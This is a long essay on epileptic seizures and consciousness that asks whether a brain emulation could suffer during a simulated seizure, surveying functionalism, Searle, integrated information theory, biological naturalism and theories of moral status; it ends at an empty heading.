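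If a person feels nothing during a two-minute convulsion and then has a headache for the rest of the day, nearly all the suffering comes after the seizure. The Epileptor has no variables for headache or confusion, so it would not represent this suffering. An accurate emulation would have to reproduce the aftermath, and a modeller who stopped observing when the seizure ended could miss the worst of the suffering.

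Epilepsy is also bad because it causes injury and dread. In *Past Trauma Is Associated With a Higher Risk*, Mariotti, Valentin and colleagues (2021) studied 107 adults with focal seizures that drugs had failed to control. About two in five had injured themselves during a seizure. Forty-eight had had at least one seizure in which they risked or feared death or serious injury, and 16 of these met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder as a result. This last figure is uncertain, since two earlier studies of other groups of patients found rates of 51% and 5%.

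Thirty-eight of the patients lived in fear of their next seizure, and 41% avoided at least one everyday situation. A participant in *Persons with Epilepsy*, an interview study, said, "sometimes I fear going down the street alone". People who never feel their seizures can still dread them, because they know they have had seizures before and may have more. An emulation that remembered its seizures could dread the next one in the same way.

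Seizures can also damage memory. In transient epileptic amnesia, the main symptom of a seizure is temporary memory loss. In *The syndrome of transient epileptic amnesia*, 88% of patients also reported losing memories of their own lives, including weddings and holidays, and some of the losses went back 30 years. New memories faded unusually fast for 74%. In temporal lobe epilepsy more generally, *Nucleus basalis functional connectivity aberrations in temporal lobe epilepsy* links memory and language problems to weakened connections between the cortex and the centres that keep it awake. Some of these connections recover if surgery stops the seizures. Losing the memory of one's wedding is a harm even if the seizures that caused the loss were not unpleasant, so seizures could harm an emulation even if it felt nothing during them.

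### Why people lose awareness

Someone who loses the use of one temporal lobe may have trouble with memory but does not normally fall unconscious, so it is not obvious why a focal seizure should impair consciousness. Hal Blumenfeld, a neurologist at Yale, and colleagues explain this with the network inhibition hypothesis. On this view, the seizure suppresses centres deep in the brain that normally keep the cortex awake, and the cortex slips into something like deep sleep, even in areas the seizure has not reached.

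Recordings from patients fit this account. According to *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model*, the temporal lobe shows fast seizure activity while the frontal and parietal cortex produces one or two slow waves per second, much as in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* adds that the seizure may both inhibit the arousal centres directly and cut off signals that normally excite them.

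In *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy* (2011), Fabrice Bartolomei and Lionel Naccache start instead from global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when distant parts of the brain, especially in the frontal and parietal lobes, share information about it. These regions must also do different things, because if they all fire in the same rhythm, together they carry little more information than one of them would alone. Bartolomei and Naccache report that patients lose consciousness when synchrony between distant regions rises sharply. They suggest that consciousness requires enough synchrony to link the regions, but not so much that their activity becomes uniform.

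The two accounts could both be right, perhaps for different seizures or different stages of the same one. If Blumenfeld is right, a person loses awareness because of what happens in the arousal centres, and a model that simulated the cortex in detail but replaced those centres with a constant signal would leave that step out. Its traces from the temporal lobe might match the patient's perfectly, but if the model could feel anything, it might stay conscious through a seizure that would have made the patient lose awareness. Excessive synchrony, by contrast, could arise in any model that simulated the connections between distant regions of the cortex and thalamus.

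### Measuring the loss

*Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* (El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues, 2022) tested whether brain signals become simpler when patients lose awareness. It analysed 36 seizures recorded by electrodes deep in the brains of 16 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy. Specialists had scored each seizure from 0, for no loss of consciousness, to 9, for complete loss. Nine seizures left consciousness intact, seven impaired it moderately and 20 profoundly.

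The researchers measured complexity with permutation entropy. To calculate it, they took a few successive readings of the signal at a time and noted only their order from lowest to highest. Three readings can come in six orders. An irregular signal produces all six about equally often and has high entropy, while a signal that keeps repeating one simple shape favours some orders and has low entropy.

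Entropy hardly changed in the seizures that left consciousness intact, and fell steeply in those that impaired it profoundly. A cut-off at a drop of 0.135 separated these two groups perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it would be on new data, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same seizures. The moderate cases fell on both sides of it. In the profound cases the loss of complexity affected both hemispheres, whereas in the mild cases it stayed mostly within the temporal lobes.

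The best evidence on absence seizures comes from Guo, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures*. They recorded 1,032 seizures in 39 children and teenagers, many of whom were doing a simple task at the time. In the harder version, the child watched a series of letters and pressed a button at every X. Correct responses fell from 84% between seizures to 36% during them. In the easier version, which required a press for every letter, correct responses fell from 83% to 58%. These averages don't describe a typical seizure, because in most seizures the child responded either to nearly everything or to almost nothing.

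In the frontal leads, slow-wave power rose to about 50 times its normal level during seizures in which the child failed to respond, but to only about 25 times when the child kept responding. The seizures with failed responses also lasted longer, 7.9 seconds on average against 3.8. Length does not explain the whole difference in power, because the activity was already stronger when these seizures began. Brain scans showed the same pattern overall. Among the 11 patients who had both kinds of seizure, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

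Neither study covers tonic-clonic seizures. Guo and colleagues recruited only patients who did not have them, and El Youssef and colleagues excluded seizures that spread into convulsions. *The Default Mode Network and Altered Consciousness in Epilepsy* (Danielson, Guo and Blumenfeld, 2011) reports some brain imaging evidence that activity falls during tonic-clonic seizures in a network that seems to support introspection, as it also does in absence seizures and in focal seizures with impaired consciousness. But *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* notes that the stiffening phase increases energy use across the frontal and parietal cortex, so a brain can be extremely active and still fail to support normal consciousness.

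The seizures that look worst on a recording may be the ones people feel least. A brief discharge near the amygdala may be terrifying, while a convulsion that involves the whole brain may feel like nothing until the person wakes up with a headache. Liu's average of simulated seizure activity over all regions would rank the convulsion higher.

Suppressing a seizure only partly could be risky. Suppose an emulation has seizures that begin with fear and then spread until it loses consciousness. A modeller who weakened the connections between its regions could keep the seizure from spreading, and so leave the emulation conscious and afraid for longer. Many human patients would accept this to avoid falling over in the street, but an emulation without a body can't fall, so it would have less to gain.

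### Forgetting a seizure is not the same as feeling nothing

People who suffered during a severe seizure and then forgot it would give the same report as people who had felt nothing, so their reports alone can't show that severe seizures go unfelt.

*Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* (Saouda, Kassem-Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes four recorded seizures in a blind 27-year-old man. In each one he cried out that he was about to die and begged people to hold him. He spoke to his mother in Urdu or English, but to the hospital staff only in English. He asked his mother whether she wanted to lose him as she had lost his sister, who really had died. Afterwards he remembered none of it, and the recording astonished him.

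Under the League's rules, these seizures impaired his consciousness, because he could not recall them. But it is very hard to believe that he felt nothing. His speech seems less automatic than the chewing movements he made at the same time, because he switched languages when a nurse came in, and he asked whether anyone could see him shaking. Saouda and colleagues suggest that the seizures stopped his brain from storing new memories while leaving him able to speak and to retrieve old ones. Temporal lobe seizures often involve the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form such memories, so failing to remember a seizure is weaker evidence that the person felt nothing when the seizure is of this kind.

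A person who doesn't respond may still be having experiences. The graduate student who felt she was floating above her body could not speak, but she was frightened. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers woke people who had been unresponsive during sleep or under anaesthesia. Some had a strong impression that they had been experiencing something, but could not say what.

Brain measurements are of limited help in judging whether a patient was conscious during a seizure. El Youssef and colleagues set their entropy cut-off by comparing entropy with a score based on a clinical examination. If a patient was terrified but could neither show it nor remember it, the researchers would have counted that seizure as one without consciousness, and the error would have affected the cut-off. Low entropy also accompanies anaesthesia and the vegetative state, but there too doctors mostly have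 to judge consciousness by what patients do or say.

The seriousness of the problem depends partly on which areas of the brain produce experience. Global workspace theory gives the frontal and parietal lobes a central role. But *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness* (2018) describes growing support for the view that experience depends on areas further back, while the frontal areas handle attention and reporting. If that is right, a seizure could disable the frontal lobes and leave someone with experiences they couldn't report. In rats, at least, some sensory processing continues during absence seizures. *Behavioral unresponsiveness and impaired auditory event-related potentials in the anterior insula* (Sumsky, Ashmeade and colleagues, 2025) notes that signals in the main sensory areas can look normal during these seizures. This makes it harder to assume that the rat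 hears nothing, though it doesn't prove that the rat hears.

The claim that seizures stop experience is strongest for full tonic-clonic seizures, in which memory, responses and normal activity across the brain fail together. It is much weaker for focal seizures with impaired consciousness. Some people may feel nothing during these seizures, but others are clearly afraid, and we can't distinguish the two groups by a lack of memory afterwards.

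### A seizure as evidence about an emulation

Anders Sandberg has suggested that a seizure might be evidence about whether an emulation is conscious. He would abandon his proposed analogy between virtual and real animals only if there were evidence against it. When Ars Technica asked him what such evidence might be, in the interview *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he said that a simple case would be electrical activity that looked nothing like the real animal's. If the model instead showed "the counterpart of an epileptic seizure", one might also conclude that "there is likely no consciousness", but this would be "getting closer to something that might be worrisome".

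As a description of what happens during a seizure, the first half of this claim fits tonic-clonic seizures fairly well, but it does not fit focal seizures in which the patient is wide awake and afraid.

A woman in the middle of a convulsion is probably not conscious, but that doesn't show she is incapable of consciousness. Likewise, if an emulation has occasional seizures, they reveal very little about what happens between them. Seizures are better evidence against consciousness in a model that seizes continuously from the moment it starts, as a badly tuned early emulation might. Such a model might never have a conscious moment. Even then, the evidence linking seizures to unconsciousness comes from biological brains, and software might not need the same patterns of activity in order to feel, if it can feel at all.

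The second half is more persuasive when the model is detailed. If a simulated brain has a seizure because its simulated cells and connections behave like real ones, it already reproduces much of how a brain works, and a small change to one parameter might give it the activity of a waking brain. A modeller who had dismissed it as unconscious because of the seizure could then make it conscious by stopping the seizure.

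A seizure alone, though, is weak evidence that a model resembles a brain, since the Epileptor and badly tuned networks can produce the same pattern. The rest of the episode would be much harder to produce by accident. In a person, varied activity gives way to a simpler pattern as the seizure spreads, then returns slowly over minutes or hours. If a detailed emulation did the same without that sequence being written into its equations, there would be good reason to worry about what it experienced, mainly before and after the seizure.

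## Whether a computed brain could feel anything

Suppose a computer runs a detailed emulation of the brain of a woman whose seizures begin with sudden fear. A seizure starts near the simulated amygdala, lasts 20 seconds and doesn't spread, so the emulation can still answer questions. When a researcher asks how it feels, the emulation says, "I'm terrified." We would believe a human patient who said this, but we should believe the emulation only if a computer that calculates a brain's activity can have experiences.

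An accurate emulation would behave the same way whether or not it felt anything, so observing it won't settle whether it does. Philosophers rely instead on thought experiments and on what theories of consciousness imply about computers.

### The functionalist case

Functionalists think a state is fear because of the role it plays. Danger usually causes it, it makes people want to get away, and it affects what they notice and remember. Elamrani (2025) explains in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* that this view allows the same mental state to occur in different physical materials, including electronic ones. Computational functionalists also hold that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Someone could accept the first view and reject the second, because some of what a brain does might not be computation.

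In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a version of functionalism. He describes a system's organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. He argues that two systems have the same experiences if they are in matching states and share this organisation in enough detail to fix how they would behave. For a brain, he thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. He holds that the laws of nature tie experience to organisation, without claiming that experience is nothing more than organisation.

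In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively accept that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

The philosopher Ned Block objected to functionalism by imagining a hundred billion people with radios, each doing the job of one neuron. Together they reproduce the organisation of a brain, but it is hard to believe that the crowd as a whole feels anything. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to believe this of a mass of cells, and yet brains do feel. He uses a thought experiment about replacing neurons to move beyond these conflicting intuitions.

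### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed an early version in 1980, in which microchips gradually take over from a person's neurons. If feeling and meaning depend on biological material, he pointed out, the person would go on talking exactly as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Chalmers turned this into an argument with the following steps:

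1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. This assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does for its neighbours.
2. They carry on until the whole brain is silicon. Since each part keeps its role, the organisation of the whole stays the same, and so does the person's behaviour.
3. Suppose that the silicon brain feels nothing. Experience must then have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
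4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron wiped out a whole field of experience. This assumes, implausibly, that the laws of nature contain jumps of a kind found nowhere else.
5. If it faded, someone halfway through has faint experiences but sincerely describes them as vivid. This is also implausible, provided that a rational conscious being with unimpaired thinking can't be wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
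6. So the silicon brain probably does feel, and feels as much as the original did.

In the woman's case, step 5 is about a stage when she feels only mild unease but insists she is terrified. She isn't lying or confused. Everything in her brain that forms beliefs is working as it did before the surgery.

The argument depends heavily on step 5. People can be badly wrong about their experiences, as when some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while the person with half a silicon brain reasons as well as anyone. His argument therefore applies directly to someone who stays clear-headed during a seizure, but not to someone who becomes confused. To cover the confused person, a functionalist needs a separate assumption, which seems reasonable, that chips that support experience the rest of the day keep doing so during the seizure.

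A second version replaces the gradual change with a switch. Suppose the woman feels terror and her silicon copy feels something quite different. If we go from one to the other in ten equal stages, at least two neighbouring stages must feel noticeably different. Surgeons take the part that differs between those two stages, about a tenth of the brain, and install the silicon version beside the neurons, with a switch that determines which one is in use. Each time they flip the switch, her experience changes, but she can't notice because her brain still processes everything in the same way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

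He also suggests that someone could in principle do this experiment and report that nothing changed. Her report would be worthless as evidence, though, because the chips guarantee that she will say this whatever happens to her experience. The argument assumes that people notice large changes in what they feel, and the experiment couldn't test that assumption.

John Searle, a critic of functionalism, accepted that experience might fade, but denied that the person would be mistaken about it. On his account, you might realise that you were going blind and try to say so, but hear your own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that this realisation would have to happen somewhere. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle can't attribute it to the chips. The graduate student who couldn't speak during her seizures is a poor comparison, because something in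 her brain had changed.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen tries to answer the argument without claiming that experience fades. One of his assumptions is that consciousness has vague boundaries, as baldness does. Partway through the replacement of a person's neurons, there might be no fact about whether the person is conscious, so they would not clearly be a conscious being with false beliefs about their own experience. This works only if experience goes from vivid to borderline without first becoming faint, which requires a further assumption about how experience depends on the brain as a whole.

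### From chips to a program

Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it shows only that a brain whose neurons have been replaced by chips could feel something. Most brain models instead run on ordinary computers, where a neuron is a set of numbers in memory and a few processors update all the neurons in turn.

Chalmers extends the argument to ordinary computers. He imagines tiny people replacing the chips, each doing the job of one neuron. One person then takes over the jobs of two, keeping a written record of each neuron's state. Eventually a single clerk does all the work, moving between billions of records. The clerk doesn't feel the woman's fear, but Chalmers thinks the whole system does. An ordinary computer is much like this system, with a processor as the clerk and memory as the records.

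This step requires the organisation to survive even though the neurons no longer act on each other directly. Someone could accept that a chip brain feels and still reject this, but they would then have to say what happens to the woman's experience as the clerks double up. At every stage she still says she is terrified, so the problem of fading experience comes back.

### Searle's simulated storm

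Searle pointed out in 1980 that no one expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. He also imagined a man simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system would give the right answers in Chinese, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand the language. He thought the simulation would copy the brain's pattern of firing but not its power to cause a mind. Another machine might have that power, he thought, but not just because it ran the right program.

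A simulated storm gets nothing wet, because wetness depends on water. But a simulated calculator really does add, as one participant observed in a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*. So the question is whether fear depends on a particular material, as wetness does, or only on the right computation, as addition does.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers proposes testing whether a property depends only on a system's organisation by replacing the system's parts one by one while keeping the pattern of cause and effect the same. A stomach rebuilt this way from pieces of metal would stop digesting, because no food would be broken down, so digestion depends on more than organisation. Chalmers thinks that beliefs and experiences would survive such a replacement, but for experiences his reason is the argument about neurons and chips. Someone who rejects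 that argument has no reason to think that fear, like addition, depends only on organisation. Harnad (2012), for example, replies in *The causal topography of cognition* that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it.

The storm example shows that we can never conclude something is present just because a computer simulates it, but it doesn't show that emulations feel nothing. Parts of a simulated seizure are clearly like the storm. For example, the Epileptor's slow variable can change without any tissue running short of oxygen. If the woman's seizure is real, it can't be because of what it does to her metabolism.

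### The objection from hardware

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason to doubt that an emulation on an ordinary computer could feel anything. It holds that consciousness depends on Φ ("big phi"), the amount that the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately.

In a toy example of integration, two lamps are each on or off, and every second each lamp copies the other's previous state. If you know the present state of both lamps, you can predict their next state. If you cut the wires and replace the missing signals with coin flips, you can no longer predict it. The pair is integrated because dividing it makes it unpredictable. If each lamp instead copied only itself, cutting the wires between them would make no difference. The actual measure is much more complicated, but it also starts from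 a table of how every possible state of the system leads to the next.

A computer that simulates the two lamps stores a number for each. A processor reads one number and writes the other, so the memory cells don't act on each other directly. The same processor could run an unrelated program a moment later. In Tononi's theory, integrated information depends on how these circuits affect each other, not on what the numbers stand for. He and his colleagues hold that an ordinary computer has very little integrated information whatever program it runs. An emulation running on brain-like hardware, with a physical part for each neuron and direct connections between them, could have much more.

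Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows a system to have almost any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychology. They think a good theory should help explain why people believe they are conscious and talk about it. A chain of simulated events, matching the one in a human brain, causes the emulated woman to say she is afraid. If that chain fully explains her words without her feeling any fear, it is hard to see why fear should help explain the same words from a human.

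A defender can reply that the emulation says these things because its builders copied someone who really was afraid. Similarly, a parrot can repeat "I'm hungry" in Latin without knowing Latin, because the phrase came from a person who did. But the emulation also answers new questions about its fear, which a parrot can't do. Those answers depend on how the emulation works now as well as on whom it was copied from, so the objection still has considerable force.

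### Whether feeling requires life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) defends the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He allows that life might not have to be based on carbon. In *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Gardels (2026) describes a prize-winning essay in which Seth makes a similar case for a wider audience.

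Seth argues, in part, that brains may do things that digital computers can't do exactly. Electric fields in the brain vary continuously, for example, and neurotransmitters diffuse through the fluid between cells. The timing of events in the brain may matter too, whereas a digital computation depends only on the order of its steps. Computers can approximate many of these processes.

Feelings probably don't require such exactness. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* argues that biological functions can't realistically depend on infinite precision. If a tiny rounding error could remove the woman's fear, the random noise in a living brain should be able to remove it too. Small errors can grow, so an emulation's seizure might differ in its details from the original's, but two seizures in the same patient also differ.

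Timing raises a harder problem. If the computer takes an hour to calculate her 20-second seizure, she would still feel 20 seconds of fear on Bostrom and Shulman's view, because they think an experience's apparent length depends on the computation. Chalmers finds it implausible that speed alone could change the character of an experience, but admits that his switching argument doesn't rule it out. A circuit that runs 180 times too slowly can't take over from neurons in a working brain. If feeling depends on processes that happen at a particular speed, the slow emulation might feel no fear.

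Seth also draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and corrects its errors. If fear is fundamentally a prediction about a body that has to stay alive, a program with no metabolism may have no basis for fear. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological account of consciousness but thinks that basing it on predictive processing is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials as a reason to doubt that anyone can convincingly separate the materials that could support consciousness from those that could not.

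A biological naturalist can answer the replacement argument by rejecting its first step. The introduction to *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an interview with Seth, notes that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include it. A functionalist will reply that the modeller should then simulate metabolism as well, because metabolism matters because of how it affects the rest of the system, and a simulated version could have the same effects. The biological naturalist disagrees, holding that a system must actually use energy to keep itself alive in order to feel anything. It's not yet clear why that should make the difference.

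*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) describes a different biological theory, defended by Block, in which consciousness arises from the way neurons pass information between electrical and chemical forms. One of Block's arguments uses an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can report only three or four letters in total, but if a cue then picks out any one row, they can report most or all of it. Block concludes that they experienced all 12 letters, including some they couldn't report.

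If he is right, that counts against theories that equate consciousness with being available for report, but it doesn't help show that consciousness needs biology. An emulation that copied every neuron would also copy the visual areas that briefly hold the 12 letters. Chalmers's version of functionalism implies that the emulation would experience all 12 letters too.

### How fine the copy must be

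Mandelbaum argues that a map of a brain's wiring, called a connectome, probably won't be enough to recreate a mind, because it leaves out the chemicals that change how neurons behave. Supporters of brain emulation often hope that the connectome will be enough.

Chemicals called neuromodulators, which include serotonin and dopamine, can switch an entire circuit on or off. Scientists mapped the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and later found that neuromodulators affect all its neurons and synapses. Hormones such as testosterone also influence behaviour but don't appear on such a map. Drugs can make someone calm, excited or sleepy, or cause hallucinations, probably without changing any connections between neurons.

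Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two main options. Either consciousness requires particular biological materials, or it depends on organisation at a level below the neuron, a view he calls subneural functionalism. Emulations could still feel under the second view, but they might need to include biochemistry or even smaller details. If an emulation had to copy a brain molecule by molecule, he thinks no one could build one for a very long time.

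This is a strong objection to treating a wiring diagram as a mind, but it is much weaker against an emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define it, which already includes neuromodulators. Chalmers likewise says that if cells other than neurons turn out to matter, the surgeons would have to replace those too.

Mandelbaum's examples also support subneural functionalism better than they support the view that feeling requires biology. Drugs and hormones change what people do, so a model without their effects should eventually behave differently from the original. For instance, the emulated woman might say she was terrified and then calm down unnaturally fast. If a more detailed model removed every such difference, these examples would give no further reason to think that real serotonin was necessary.

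He also suggests that desire may involve feeling. If so, an emulation that felt nothing would have no desires, and he expects that it would not do anything on its own. On his view, if the woman spontaneously begged the researcher to stop her seizure, that would be some evidence that she feels, because an unfeeling copy should lack the motivation to beg. A critic could reply that simulated neurons would produce the begging with or without desire, but that would mean he is wrong that unfeeling emulations would do nothing on their own.

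### The replay experiment

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) challenges functionalism with a simulation of five neurons. Each neuron receives signals from three of the others, and two input nodes connect the network to a simulated eye. Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light turns on only one node, and one neuron fires.

The researchers showed the network green light and recorded the voltage of every neuron. They then played the recording back through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects just enough current to correct any difference. The target at each moment was the recorded voltage.

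| Light | Clamp | What the clamp does | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | Nothing | All five |
| Red | Off | Nothing | One |
| Red | On | Supplies the missing input | All five |
| Green | On | Injects no current | All five |

The most important case is the last one, with green light and the clamp on. The neurons' firing already matches the recording, so the clamp never intervenes, and they cause each other to fire exactly as they would without it. But the network can no longer do anything else, because if the light had been red, the clamp would have forced all five neurons to fire anyway.

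Suppose that the network's computation makes it experience green. Gidon and colleagues don't claim that five neurons really do this, and they invite readers to substitute any larger network. A computation normally includes what the system would do with other inputs. The clamp removes those possibilities and so changes the computation, which should change or even end the experience, even though the activity in the brain stays the same. They conclude that what a brain actually does differs from the computation that functionalists identify with experience.

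A functionalist who held that the right sequence of states is enough, regardless of alternatives, would make consciousness far too common. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost anything that passes through a series of states, even a rock, can be matched to the steps of a program. David Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* avoids this problem by requiring reliable connections between states, including states that never occur. His account therefore depends on the alternatives that the clamp removes.

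The simulation makes the case concrete but adds little to the argument, because anyone who understands a voltage clamp could predict that the clamp would inject no current when the voltage is already right. Functionalists have at least three possible answers.

They could accept the result on the grounds that a clamp monitoring every neuron is part of the system, so connecting it changes what the system is, even if the clamp never acts. Gidon and colleagues argue that, in computational terms, the clamp does belong to the machine, and note that integrated information theory has the same consequence, because Φ depends on what a system could do as well as on what it does. But this answer is a problem for Chalmers, because his switching argument relied on the idea that people notice large changes in their experience, and a person whose experience vanished because of an idle clamp would go on describing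 it as before. He could reply that someone who can no longer respond to anything new isn't a rational subject.

Another answer is that the neurons keep their capacity to respond differently to red light, even though the clamp would stop them from doing so. In the same way, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if you drop it. On this account, the network still performs the original computation while the clamp is in place but inactive, so its experience doesn't change.

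A functionalist could also require that the parts cause one another's activity, regardless of what would have happened under other conditions. An idle clamp leaves this causation intact, but a device that overwrote every neuron's voltage would destroy it. A rock would fail this requirement because its parts don't affect each other the way neurons do.

The appeal to the neurons' own capacities seems the best of these answers, because it keeps the requirement that rules out rocks and doesn't let an idle device affect experience. But functionalists would then need to explain which devices are part of a system and which merely obstruct it, and this distinction could matter in an emulation, where everything is code.

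### One frightened emulation

The views give different answers about the woman in the focal seizure:

| View | Is she afraid? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's functionalism | Yes, as much as the original would be | Finding that the model leaves out relevant organisation |
| Subneural functionalism | Only if the model includes enough detail below the neuron | Adding the missing chemistry |
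| Searle's view | No | Building a machine with the brain's causal powers |
| Integrated information theory | Almost certainly not on an ordinary computer | Running her on hardware connected like a brain |
| Biological naturalism | No | Making a system that is alive |

If Chalmers is right that experience depends on how a brain is organised and not on what it is made of, the emulated patient's fear during a seizure is real, because the organisation that produces fear in a human brain is also producing it in her. She can be afraid without being in danger, just as abnormal brain activity can frighten a human patient when there is no threat.

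If Searle is right, a computer emulating a frightened woman only calculates what would happen to her, much as a flood model calculates which streets would be under water. There would be no one in the computer to feel afraid or be comforted, even if the calculation were perfectly accurate and doctors could learn from it how to treat the woman whose brain was emulated.

Functionalism doesn't imply that every copy of the seizure involves fear. Suppose a researcher saves all the emulated person's simulated voltages and later plays them back on a screen. The stored values don't cause one another, and they would stay the same if someone asked her a different question. A functionalist who thinks fear requires states that cause one another, or that would change with different input, can say the playback is only a record of her fear. Running the emulation again from a saved state is different because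 her simulated neurons would interact again, though this doesn't settle whether the second run adds to the harm.

We can't determine which view is right from the recording of the seizure, because her traces, her answers and the drop in signal complexity if the seizure spread would be the same on all of them. The hardware she runs on could matter more. If integrated information theory is right, a researcher who moved her from an ordinary computer to brain-like chips, perhaps just to save electricity, could make her feel fear that had only been simulated before, without changing anything in the model.

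## What gives a mind moral status and how existing models measure up

If the emulated woman really is terrified during her seizure, she is a moral patient under almost any theory of moral status. She can suffer, remembers her life, wants things, and can tell the researcher to stop. Today's brain models have at most fragments of these features, so whether they have moral status depends on which features confer it.

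### Suffering and having a life

One answer is that the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status. In the eighteenth century the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. In the 1970s Peter Singer argued that giving a being's interests less weight because it belongs to another species is a prejudice like racism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* explains. On this view a simulated mouse that felt fear would count morally, even if it forgot the fear a second later.

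Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, held that a being has value of its own if it is the subject of a life. This means it has desires, beliefs, memories and expectations, and its life can go well or badly for it, regardless of its use to others. Epilepsy can harm such a being in many ways, including by making it dread the next seizure. A creature that felt pain but had no memory or expectations could suffer during a seizure without being capable of that dread.

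It would be hard to justify ignoring a creature even if it could do nothing but feel pain. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, an essay on an online forum, describes a hypothetical person who torments a series of emulations for a few minutes each, and argues that what happens in those minutes matters whether or not the victim goes on existing.

A being may not even need the capacity to suffer to have moral status. One reader of the essay imagines a "Vulcan" whose experiences are as rich as a human's but never pleasant or unpleasant, and doubts that it would be acceptable to kill five Vulcans to save one human. If the reader is right, removing an emulation's ability to suffer would not by itself make it acceptable to delete the emulation.

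### Things that are good or bad for someone

Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, a summary of her book on animals, also concludes that all sentient beings have moral standing, but for different reasons. She is a follower of Immanuel Kant, and her argument begins with what it means for something to be good for someone:

1. Whatever helps a thing perform its function is "functionally" good for it. Oil is functionally good for a hinge.
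2. An organism's function is to survive and reproduce, so food is functionally good for it.
3. Animals pursue what is functionally good for them as the aim of their actions. They are conscious, so things can go well or badly from their own point of view. Korsgaard calls this having a final good.
4. When people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as good absolutely, and expect others to respect that. They do so simply because they are creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
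5. Other animals are also creatures of this kind, so people have to treat what is good for an animal as good absolutely too.

Kant would have rejected step 4. He thought people are ends in themselves because they can make and follow moral laws together, which animals can't do. Korsgaard replies in *The philosophical necessity of animal rights* (Prospect, 2018) that before we make any laws, we decide that something matters because it is good for us or for someone we care about. A strict Kantian could answer that this decision has authority only because a rational being makes it. But people in pain don't usually think their pain matters because they can reason about it.

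For Korsgaard, what is good for a creature is to function well, and pleasure is partly a way of perceiving this. On her view, a convulsion that nobody feels still seems to be bad for the person, because their brain has stopped working properly, and the bliss of an ecstatic seizure seems to be a mistaken perception that they are functioning well. If only pleasure and pain matter, the unfelt convulsion does no harm in itself, and the ecstatic seizure is good for the person while it lasts.

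Her view also explains why nothing is good or bad for a region in the Epileptor. Resting is no better for it than seizing, because its only function is the one the modeller gives it, and a modeller who studies epilepsy wants it to seize.

An emulated person fits the account less well. Her hunger and pain would steer her towards what was good for a body she no longer has, but her survival depends on a working computer, which she can't feel. Another reader of the emulation essay points out that she could know her pain wasn't protecting her from anything. That makes it odd to describe her feelings as guides to her own survival. But being pointless surely wouldn't make her pain matter less.

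### Minds that cannot think or feel at the moment

A woman having a convulsion can't reason and may feel nothing, but she is still a moral patient. Her status must therefore depend on something more lasting than what she is doing or feeling at the time.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for infants and people with severe cognitive impairments, who are not rational in Kant's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* suggests that no existing theory fully explains why these humans have full moral status if most animals do not. Allen Wood, another Kantian, extends moral status to beings that have had reason, could develop it, or have some of what it requires. Korsgaard argues that an infant is a person at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of creature, and that someone who has lost the ability to reason is a rational being who can't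 function properly. On her view, moral standing belongs to the subject of the whole life.

These accounts all cover an emulated woman who has occasional seizures. They are harder to apply to an emulation that seizes from its first moment until its deletion, as a badly tuned early one might. If the emulation came from a scan of a human brain, Korsgaard could perhaps call it a human mind that can't function properly. But if another modeller happened to produce exactly the same program by trying random connections, it would seem odd to call it a damaged human mind, even though the two programs do the same things and, if they feel anything, feel the same things.

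### Material and origin

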